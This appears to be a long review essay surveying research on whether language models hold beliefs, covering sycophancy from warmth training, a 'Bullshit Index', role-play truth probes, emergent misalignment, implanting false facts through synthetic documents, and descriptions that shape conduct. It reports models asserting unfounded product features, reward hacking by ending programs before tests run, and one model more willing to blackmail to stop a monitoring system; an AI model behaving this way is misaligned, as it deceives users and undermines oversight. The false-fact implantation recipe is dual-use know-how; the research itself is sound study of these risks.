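| The user's message | Extra errors (percentage points) |
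|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With any emotion | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstracts of both versions report an increase of 10 to 30 points. This is much larger than the simple average for the four sets of questions, 6.8 points, or the main estimate, 7.43 points, which allows for differences between tests and between models. Neither version explains where the range comes from. The losses were much larger for Qwen than for GPT-4o in some conditions, so 30 points is probably the result for the worst combination of model and message. The researchers' announcement supports this reading, as it describes warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate" (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). The main estimate is a better guide to the typical effect on a plain question.

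The models mostly kept their general knowledge. Warm and original models scored similarly on MMLU and on a test of school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about equally often. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the main estimate to 6.99 points.

These results suggest that the larger models hadn't simply forgotten the facts. The effect of sadness also suggests this. A user's sadness is no evidence about the shape of the Earth, so if a model is more likely to agree that the Earth is flat when the user is sad, something besides evidence is affecting its answer. A user's opinion, by contrast, is some evidence, because users are often right, and a model that moves towards it may just be revising an estimate too readily. However, the study didn't examine the models' activations, and MMLU's questions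 differ from those in the four tests, so some representations may have changed as well.

To test whether warmth caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The first version of the study did this with two models and the *Nature* version with three. The cold models' results ranged from 3 points more errors than the original model to 13 points fewer. This is evidence that the increase in errors depended on the style of the replies, not just on fine-tuning with these conversations.

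*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that another control is necessary: a model trained on the same conversations without any special tone. The objection has some force. Suppose the old ChatGPT replies made models 4 points less accurate whatever their style, and a cold style made them 4 points more accurate. The cold models would then look unchanged, and warmth would seem to cause all the lost accuracy. The paper also proposes training models to use a warm tone in some areas and a direct or professional one in others, which might avoid the drawbacks of being warm in every reply.

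Ibrahim and colleagues found similar but smaller and less consistent losses when they instructed models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but made seven of them more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. In the cases where the instruction removed sycophancy, the model must already have had the information for a better answer.

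### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the right effect. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a measure of how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs.

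For each statement, their Bullshit Index uses the model's degree of belief p, between 0 and 1, and its claim y, which is 1 if it says that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims:

r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average belief in the statements the model says are true, m₀ is the average belief in those it says are false, s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it says are true.

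Suppose a seller has four televisions and thinks the chances that they have a certain feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| The seller claims the feature for | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The two likeliest | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The two least likely | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The likeliest and the least likely | 0 | 1 |
| All but the least likely | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A seller who lies consistently, claiming the feature only for the two televisions least likely to have it, gets as low an index as an honest seller. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting, because the liar's claims still depend on what the liar believes.

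Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each of 1,200 scenarios, an assistant in an online shop saw the details of three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. Each scenario had three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Another language model judged what the assistant had claimed.

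To measure the assistant's belief, they asked it separately whether the product had the feature, with 1 for yes and 2 for no, and read the belief from the probability of the first token of its answer. They compared these beliefs with the claims in the original scenarios. Preference training raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The claims themselves also changed greatly. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model said the cheapest product had the feature.

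| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The assistant had information about this feature for two of the three microwaves, but not for the cheapest. Before training, the assistant said it was unclear whether the cheapest one had the button. After training, it said all three had it and recommended the cheapest.

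Training multiplied the odds of a yes by about 6 when the product had the feature, 21 when there was no information and 16 when it lacked the feature. If a yes had earned the same extra reward whatever the facts were, the exponential tilt would have multiplied the odds equally in all three cases. Instead, training increased the odds most where a yes was unfounded or false. A yes was still most common when it was true, so the claims depended on the facts to some extent.

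Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less likely to report what they represented as true, and did less to change the representation. As evidence, the trained models often said a product had a feature even when their measured belief that it did was low. Similarly, preference training left GPT-2's toxic features in place but made them less active. A shop assistant that represents a television as lacking a feature, but says the opposite, still has a state that could serve as a belief, though that state has less influence on what the assistant says.

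The index is a flawed measure of indifference, however. The seller who claims the feature for every television except the one least likely to have it gets 0.35, though belief determines every claim. This seller has only lowered the confidence needed to say yes. Smolin and Wilder's analysis separated a model's estimate from the threshold at which it acts, but a single correlation combines the two.

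The index also depends on how much the beliefs vary. Liang and colleagues calculated an index of 0.987 for GPT-4o in scenarios where the assistant knew something bad about a product, such as that a fund was risky, and the claim was whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model is nearly certain that every such statement is true, there is hardly any variation in belief for disclosure to correlate with, so even an assistant that usually disclosed the problem could have an index close to 1. The table of these results also contains an error. It lists a correlation of −0.13 beside the index of 0.987, but the formula would give 0.87 for that correlation. All the entries would fit the formula if the correlations were a tenth as large.

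The measure of belief is also questionable. It uses the probabilities the same model gives for the first word of its answer, and post-training can turn a moderate probability into near certainty even when the evidence hasn't changed. The belief question allows only yes or no, even when the assistant has no information. Liang and colleagues accept that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The table of claims avoids these problems because it compares what the assistant said with what the researchers had told it.

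In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that language models have no beliefs to measure, and that the indifference to truth lies in a reward that favours fluent, confident answers over well-supported ones. This explanation fits the shop experiment, which rewarded customer satisfaction. It goes too far as a general account of post-training, since developers can reward accuracy and even accurate confidence, as Damani and colleagues did. It also doesn't explain why a model that no longer reports a fact may still be able to use it.

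### A modern model playing Darwin

A model can also say false things because it is playing someone who believed them. If a developer trains a model to answer as Charles Darwin would have in 1882, it will say that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, which physicists no longer believe exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether such a model also represents the claim as true.

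They used ten historical figures as characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on related topics that the character would have rejected. If training only made a model more accepting of falsehoods, its treatment of both groups should change equally.

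Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B each character in four ways:

- A prompt described the character.
- The conversation began with up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model to imitate 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Character training began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The developers used preference training to favour answers that fitted it over the model's own, then fine-tuned the model on descriptions of itself as the character.

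The prompt and the persona fine-tuning both got the model to play the character well. When asked for details such as its name, birthplace and era, the model answered as the character every time with the prompt and 98 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. Another language model rated how well the model's general outlook fitted the character, giving it 59 out of 100 with the prompt and 87 after fine-tuning. The biographical facts were less effective. Even after 32 of them, the model adopted the identity about half the time.

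To measure what the model represented as true, the researchers built a linear probe from true and false statements, much as Marks and Tegmark had. They scaled the probe's output so that it averaged 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones in that model. Fine-tuning can alter a truth direction, so they built a new probe for each model whose parameters they changed.

Persona fine-tuning hardly affected these truth scores. Scores for claims the character would have believed rose by 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements from the same era scored 0.86. So a model could speak fluently as Darwin and still represent the aether as much less true than something Darwin got right.

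Two further tests measured behaviour. Both began with a conversation in which the researchers had written the model's reply, and that reply made the false claim. In the challenge test, the user then said, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the generalisation test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. After the claim about the aether, for example, the user might ask whether light could cross completely empty space.

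After persona fine-tuning, the model defended 14 per cent of the character's false beliefs when challenged and used 35 per cent in its reasoning. It defended 65 per cent of true statements from the same era, so it didn't give in to every challenge. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so it wasn't simply abandoning the role. The model was also more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores. It defended about 7 per cent of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it.

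Character training had a much stronger effect on behaviour. The model reasoned from 70 per cent of the character's false beliefs and defended 62 per cent of them, almost as often as the persona fine-tuned model had defended truths. It defended only 13.5 per cent of the false claims the character would have rejected. It also denied modern facts, such as those discovered after the character's death, 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

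These two tests roughly match those suggested by philosophers' accounts of belief. A model that reasons from a claim uses it as a premise, as a descriptive state should allow. Standing by a claim is weaker evidence of belief, because a reasonable believer might give some weight to the disagreement of many experts. A model could also defend an earlier statement or reason from it just to stay consistent within the conversation, although the ordinary model rarely did so.

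### Narrow training and broad misalignment

The largest effects in the study came from training that didn't describe a character. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues introduced it in work that *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then, for instance, recommended illegal acts or expressed disturbing views in conversations unrelated to code. Later researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice.

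According to the persona selection model, training a language model on harmful medical advice makes it more likely to play a character who behaves badly everywhere, because an assistant that gives such advice is probably malicious or careless in other ways. On this view, the training needn't change the facts that the model represents, just as playing Darwin doesn't.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They used 13 groups of statements, some on charged subjects such as historical atrocities, violence and rule by AI, and others on kindness or plain facts. The table compares the misaligned Llama 3.3 70B with the same model after the two kinds of training on historical characters.

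| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The truth scores for emergent misalignment and character training are hard to compare directly because they were calculated differently and at different layers of the network. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment is the average rise for the two groups of statements whose scores rose most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average rise for all 13 groups was 0.11. The 0.124 for character training is the difference between the change in score for claims the character would have believed and the change for claims the character would have rejected, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers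 measured emergent misalignment, the difference was 0.201.

The figure from layer 56 is more reliable than the one from layer 30. When the original model's probe was tested on ordinary true and false statements in a conversation, it was no better than guessing at layer 30 but worked well at layer 56. On the same measure at layer 56, persona fine-tuning gave a difference of −0.03. So character training changed the representation more than persona fine-tuning did, but the gap between character training and emergent misalignment is smaller than it appears in the table. The order was the same in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, with rises of 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

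The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the set of bad medical advice. Her false beliefs rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the claims about atrocities in the matching misaligned model. The model defended 3 per cent of Lovelace's false beliefs, while the misaligned model defended 46 per cent of its false claims. The main misaligned model had the same amount of medical data but a rise of only 0.28, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact sizes.

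The 56 per cent defence rate for emergent misalignment needs a different interpretation. It covers all 13 groups, including plainly false claims such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models defended these claims and reasoned from them at high rates too, although the claims' truth scores barely changed in Llama. The misaligned Llama also defended only 35 per cent of true statements, whereas models without this training defended true statements more often than false ones.

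Sturgeon and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the misaligned model isn't just refusing to back down. But we would also expect a character who wants to mislead people to stand by falsehoods and give up truths. Such a character could say that Paris is in Germany, and reason as if it were, without believing it. So for plain facts, training may have changed how the model's claims depend on what it represents as true. The evidence that the representation itself changed is stronger for atrocities, where both the truth scores and the behaviour shifted.

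The misaligned models usually behaved well. The researchers asked each of them 24 open-ended questions 50 times and counted the answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned. The rate was 6 per cent for Llama, 10 per cent for Qwen 3 8B and 12.6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B. A model could come to represent atrocities differently and still usually give acceptable answers if its internal state had shifted slightly and only occasionally changed what it said. Alternatively, statements praising dictators may themselves have brought out the bad character, in which case the probe was measuring a state that ordinary questions rarely produce.

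A Llama model trained on three harmful datasets together gave misaligned answers 38 per cent of the time, and its score for the claims about atrocities rose by 0.51. Scores for ordinary factual claims also rose, so part of the increase wasn't specific to harmful content.

Bad medical advice is also largely false, so training on it may have directly changed the model's picture of the world, rather than doing so through a change in values. Training on false facts can also produce misalignment. To separate these two explanations, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a Qwen model on insecure code, which is bad practice but contains no false statements. Denials of atrocities still rose by 0.23, even though only 1.3 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. But claims in favour of rule by AI fell by 0.36 and claims in favour of betrayal fell by 0.31, which is hard to explain if the model had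 adopted a generally evil outlook.

### What the truth scores measure

Sturgeon and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how far each kind of training had turned the truth direction. For emergent misalignment, the similarity was 0.58 in Llama (an angle of about 55 degrees) and lower in the two Qwen models.

They contrast this with a similarity of 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, and suggest that emergent misalignment changes a model's worldview whereas role-play selects a character already in the model. But the 0.97 comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training, so character training turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did. Two probes can also sort the same statements well while pointing in different directions, so the angle alone doesn't show how much the model's view of the world has changed.

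To check whether the new probes had created the effect, the researchers also scored the misaligned models with the original probe and scale. In Llama, the rise for denials of atrocities was then 0.48 instead of 0.29. The results for character training were less stable. In Llama, the difference fell from 0.201 to 0.04 with the original probe and scale, but rose to 0.39 when they kept the original probe's direction and recalculated its scale for the trained model. The effect was positive in every version, but its size depended heavily on the scale.

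The scores might also reflect plausibility instead of belief. Claims that an educated person once believed tend to sound reasonable. Their scores rose by 0.05 to 0.43, so they were already about 0.38 before persona fine-tuning, well above the 0 for ordinary false statements. If the probe partly measures how likely a sentence is, it might score extremist claims higher in a model trained to speak like an extremist because that model assigns them a higher probability of appearing in text it reads or writes.

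Some of the results count against a simple version of this explanation. Persona fine-tuning made a model much more likely to make claims Darwin would have made, but hardly changed their truth scores. A separate probe distinguished the false claims a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was right 95 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth score doesn't just measure what the current character would say. It could still depend on the model's general estimate of how plausible a claim is, which is closer to belief but not the same thing.

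The tests of emergent misalignment are also hard to interpret because many of their "false" statements are value judgements, such as that people should break promises to friends when it is inconvenient, or that torture is sometimes permissible. If the scores of these statements rise, the model may have come to approve of such things, and the truth direction may be detecting that approval. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that moral value influenced models' ratings of grammar and price.

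Holocaust denials are different because they make claims about what happened. They were among the statements whose scores rose most in all three misaligned models. In Llama, scores for conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Moon landings were staged, rose by 0.16, compared with only 0.01 for claims about capitals and mountains. If the training changed the model's values, that change therefore seems to have affected its representation of facts mainly where those facts are morally or politically charged. The tests of cities and chemical elements that Du and colleagues used wouldn't have detected this.

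Ordinary post-training may change a model's general outlook too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave models an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (having purposes of its own). The Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers were within the normal human range for good, safe and alive. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. One-sentence prompts such as "You are a philosopher" had little effect on the answers of eight other post-trained models, so the outlook seems more stable than the character a model is asked to play.

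Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that worldviews lie deeper than personas, but they measured only the models' answers. The base model may score like a person because it predicts how people fill in questionnaires. The post-trained model may score lower because it answers as a sober, scientific assistant would, with no change in what the network represents about the world. A truth probe could help show whether those representations changed, but "the world is good" is partly a value judgement, so the probe might again mix approval with belief.

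## When training on false facts changes values

Sturgeon and colleagues used insecure code to study training data that is harmful but not false. Other researchers have studied harmless falsehoods, such as wrong answers to school mathematics problems. If a model's beliefs and values were separate, training it on such falsehoods should change only its beliefs.

### How to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried out synthetic document fine-tuning in four steps:

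1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific examples, write them and revise them.
3. Put a short tag at the start of each document, which the loss ignores, and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
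4. Fine-tune a chat model to predict all this text token by token, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

The documents give the model false evidence, not instructions about what to say. The model is like Anscombe's detective, still correcting his list to match the evidence, when somebody has forged that evidence.

Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared it with a system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) written to be as convincing as possible, and with mechanistic editing, which directly alters the parameters that link a subject to a fact. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. To see whether a model used this claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.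 Models with the system prompt or the document training generally relied on the false claim in such tasks, but models changed by mechanistic editing usually did not.

The system prompt did much worse than the document training when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Models with the system prompt often gave up the claim, while models trained on the documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, letting the model reason for longer didn't consistently weaken implanted beliefs.

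The claims that stayed brittle contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We would expect a belief to serve as a premise in both tasks.

Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, after either document training or prompting. It therefore couldn't distinguish a belief that survives a challenge from one that doesn't. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and built probes specifically to tell true from false. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the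 five about earlier news events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up on expressions of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

### A false fact in the prompt

Document training requires a new run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appeared in a special field of its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims, on subjects from astronomy to video games, and hundreds of documents for many of them. They then trained Qwen3 8B to predict each document after seeing its claim in the field. Some documents were about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign that a claim was false. They also trained the model on ordinary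 requests with the field missing, empty or irrelevant, so that it would otherwise behave normally.

The model learned to act on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, it did so 65 per cent of the time after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. But it sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" something, which suggested it was following the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. This could teach the model to hide its source, so they also needed a measure that didn't depend on what the model wrote.

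The falsity score comes from a Jacobian lens, which multiplies the activations in a middle layer by a fitted matrix to estimate which words those activations make the model more likely to write. The score is the number of words among the top ten that mean "false", "wrong" or something similar. The original model's average score was 0.53 when it had just read a false claim in the field and 0.01 when it had just read a true fact. After the document training, both scores were about 0.01. A model with ordinary document training on one claim scored 0.01 for that claim but 0.32 for other false claims.

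The training may have lowered these scores by weakening the model's general tendency to register falsehood, rather than by making it believe each claim. It also reduced the score for well-known falsehoods elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3.

Sutradhar and Roger also had a user challenge the model twice, the second time saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false claim in 0.6 per cent of conversations, the trained model in 47 per cent, and the model with added reinforcement learning in 55 per cent. Models trained separately on each claim resisted the challenges better. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to abandon claims with higher falsity scores (the correlation between the score and keeping the claim was −0.37), but before it there was almost no correlation (0.03). The method was less convincing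 in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which often acted on a new claim but at most 20 per cent of the time did so without citing the prompt.

Training on one false claim can also affect unrelated beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite". The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 1 per cent. The average was 34 per cent for models given ordinary document training on a single claim, and 12 per cent for the model trained to believe claims in the prompt.

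### Harmless errors and misaligned answers

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether such training can affect values too. They told a model to give wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated every version, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels. In an example from a smaller model, the answers to a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower were Madrid at level one, London at level three and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at level five.

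They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level in each area, and on correct answers for comparison. To measure misalignment, they used the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment and a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to the first set rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after the worst. In all four areas, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers, with correlations above 0.8 on the first set of questions and above 0.7 on the second. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was mostly unaffected.

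Few developers would train a model on nonsense, but many update models with new facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 12 single facts that the original model clearly believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They generated false answers to 120 questions about each fact in two ways:

- The *instructed* version told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis of a stated falsehood such as that Remain had won, and never to admit that it was false.
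- The *immersive* version described a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

They removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and confident false answers. A truth probe then measured the surviving belief in the true fact:

(average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

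Here, s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive value means the model still represents the true version as truer.

All the models trained on instructed answers asserted the falsehood, but those that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its remaining belief predicted, and the 0.96 appears to exclude it.

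The immersive answers did less harm for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, where the two versions tied for a fact about mitochondria. Most models trained on immersive answers had a surviving belief below zero, meaning the probe rated the falsehood as truer than the fact. Even at the same level of surviving belief, their misalignment rose more slowly.

Checking the training data would have given a developer little warning. Two automatic filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.25 per cent of any set of false answers, but at least 76 per cent of the bad medical and financial advice used for comparison. The researchers also compared the training answers with persona vectors. On average, both versions scored higher than true answers for traits such as dishonesty, but the scores didn't predict which version would do more damage.

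### Conflict or a dishonest character

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it believes. This would explain both the effect of surviving belief and the advantage of a coherent story.

The persona selection model can explain the same results. Suppose an honest assistant makes a mistake like "Madrid" once in a hundred answers and one like "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" once in a million, while a dishonest assistant gives each kind of answer one time in ten. The first answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is dishonest by 10, and the second by 100,000. Training on worse errors would therefore make a dishonest character much more likely, which might lead to other bad behavior. After training on the five levels, the traits that increased most were in fact dishonesty, overconfidence and a willingness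 to manipulate people.

On this explanation, the model's true belief could survive because of the dishonesty. As Frankfurt pointed out, a liar has to keep track of the truth. Training a model to play a liar would therefore favor keeping a representation of the referendum's real result, while training it to play a sincere speaker from a world where the result was different would not.

The instructed answers may also contain subtle signs that their writer was lying. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed answers that hinted at the truth, but Amram found that a base model could detect a hidden hostile intention even in ordinary-looking advice. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the instructed and immersive answers apart 89 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent for a fact it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50. The low score on the unseen fact is evidence against an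 obvious difference in vocabulary, but a large language model could detect much subtler patterns.

The two experiments also give conflicting evidence about belief. In the single-fact experiment, misalignment was greatest when the probe still clearly separated the truth from the falsehood. In the experiment with five levels of error, the probe separated them less clearly as the training answers got worse and misalignment rose. The evidence that those models still believed the truth came from multiple-choice questions. A theory about conflict between assertion and belief needs a measure of belief that gives consistent results in both experiments.

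One way to separate the two explanations would be to leave the instruction to answer wrongly in the training data. The model would still assert what it disbelieved, but the instruction would give it an innocent reason to do so. If the conflict between belief and assertion is enough to cause misalignment, the instruction should make little difference. If misalignment arises because the model infers a dishonest character, the instruction should reduce it substantially.

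A similar intervention does help with reward hacking, which is getting a reward by cheating, such as by ending a program before the tests can run. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests to teach Llama 3.3 70B to cheat, and the model became broadly misaligned. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This supports the idea that the effect of training on a behaviour depends on what the behaviour implies about the character.

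Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same result by implanting a belief. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses and is compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view, defended it when challenged and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents alone had made the model more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, so they may have strengthened the association between cheating and bad behaviour.

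The character explanation seems better supported, but belief still matters. A model can recognise an answer as a lie only if it has some representation of the truth. If harmless falsehoods cause misalignment because the model recognises them as lies, then what it believes about the world helps determine which values it learns from an example.

### Descriptions that become conduct

Describing a behaviour can also change how a model acts, even without examples of the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, each with a different task, and then asked it to reply as one of them. One was Pangolin, and the model learned to answer in German from statements that Pangolin did so. Repeating one description of each chatbot 300 times had no clear effect. With 300 different paraphrases, the model performed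 the right task 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before training. Even small models could learn to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder.

Berglund and colleagues also showed that a description can change what a model learns from rewards. They asked a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward of up to one point for a positive review and ten more for writing in German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote in German 88 per cent of the time, while one trained only on descriptions of the other chatbots never learned to earn the bonus.

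Later experiments applied the same idea to descriptions of real AI systems. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported preliminary findings that training on documents discussing whether Claude tends to cheat could make a model cheat more or less often, even though none of the documents demonstrated cheating.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. For a third model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to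 choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, both in situations that the synthetic documents covered and in situations that they didn't.

| Text about AI in training | Situations covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

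The increase from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse, because guessing between two options would give 50 per cent. The good examples had a much clearer effect, which extended to new situations and survived post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the post-trained model with the good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one with ordinary text. But besides describing a general character, the documents showed AI systems choosing the good action thousands of times for each situation covered.

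*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, between pretraining and post-training. Two models trained on different documents could then learn different values from identical examples of good behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how fragile this effect is. They invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about fairness, and another described dispatchers who minimise costs. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter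 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2 per cent, with examples of the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. When the final training covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the charter model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model not trained on the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them.

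Jose and Stastny found a similar limit. Their documents couldn't break the association between cheating and bad behaviour, but another set, which described AI systems that cheat as judging actions by their consequences, created a new association. After training on these documents, learning to cheat made the model give this kind of moral reasoning more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect on its own.

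### When a belief makes itself true

Tice and colleagues call the effects of such documents self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that the Assistant will tell the truth, and writes the Assistant's replies by sampling from its predictions, the prediction helps to make itself true. By contrast, a model's confidence that gravity follows an inverse cube law has no effect on gravity.

A model that samples the Assistant's actions from its own predictions is accurate about itself whether it predicts that the Assistant will choose the bad action 45 per cent of the time or 9 per cent. For most questions, evidence favours one answer, but here many answers would be true if the model adopted them. A developer therefore can't use accuracy to choose which prediction to teach, and has to ask how the model ought to behave.

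On Shea's account, such a state can have both directions of fit. When a model reads a news story about an AI system, its expectation that such systems tell the truth is descriptive, because it is useful if they do. When the model writes as the Assistant, the same expectation is directive, because it is useful for producing truthful replies. The motor command for raising an arm also has both roles.

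But a belief can make itself true without being a desire. A student who is sure she will fail an exam may stop revising and fail, even though she badly wants to pass. By Ward's standard, a model would have the goal of following the charter only if it could find other ways to do so when the usual one was blocked. The dispatcher experiment didn't test this, but it did test persistence. After training without conflicting examples, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew even as its price rose. After training that included the 2 per cent of conflicting examples, the model switched away from that crew much more as the price rose.

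Baines and colleagues also found that a description can still affect what a model says after losing much of its influence on what the model does. After the conflicting examples, the charter model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before but rarely followed it. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

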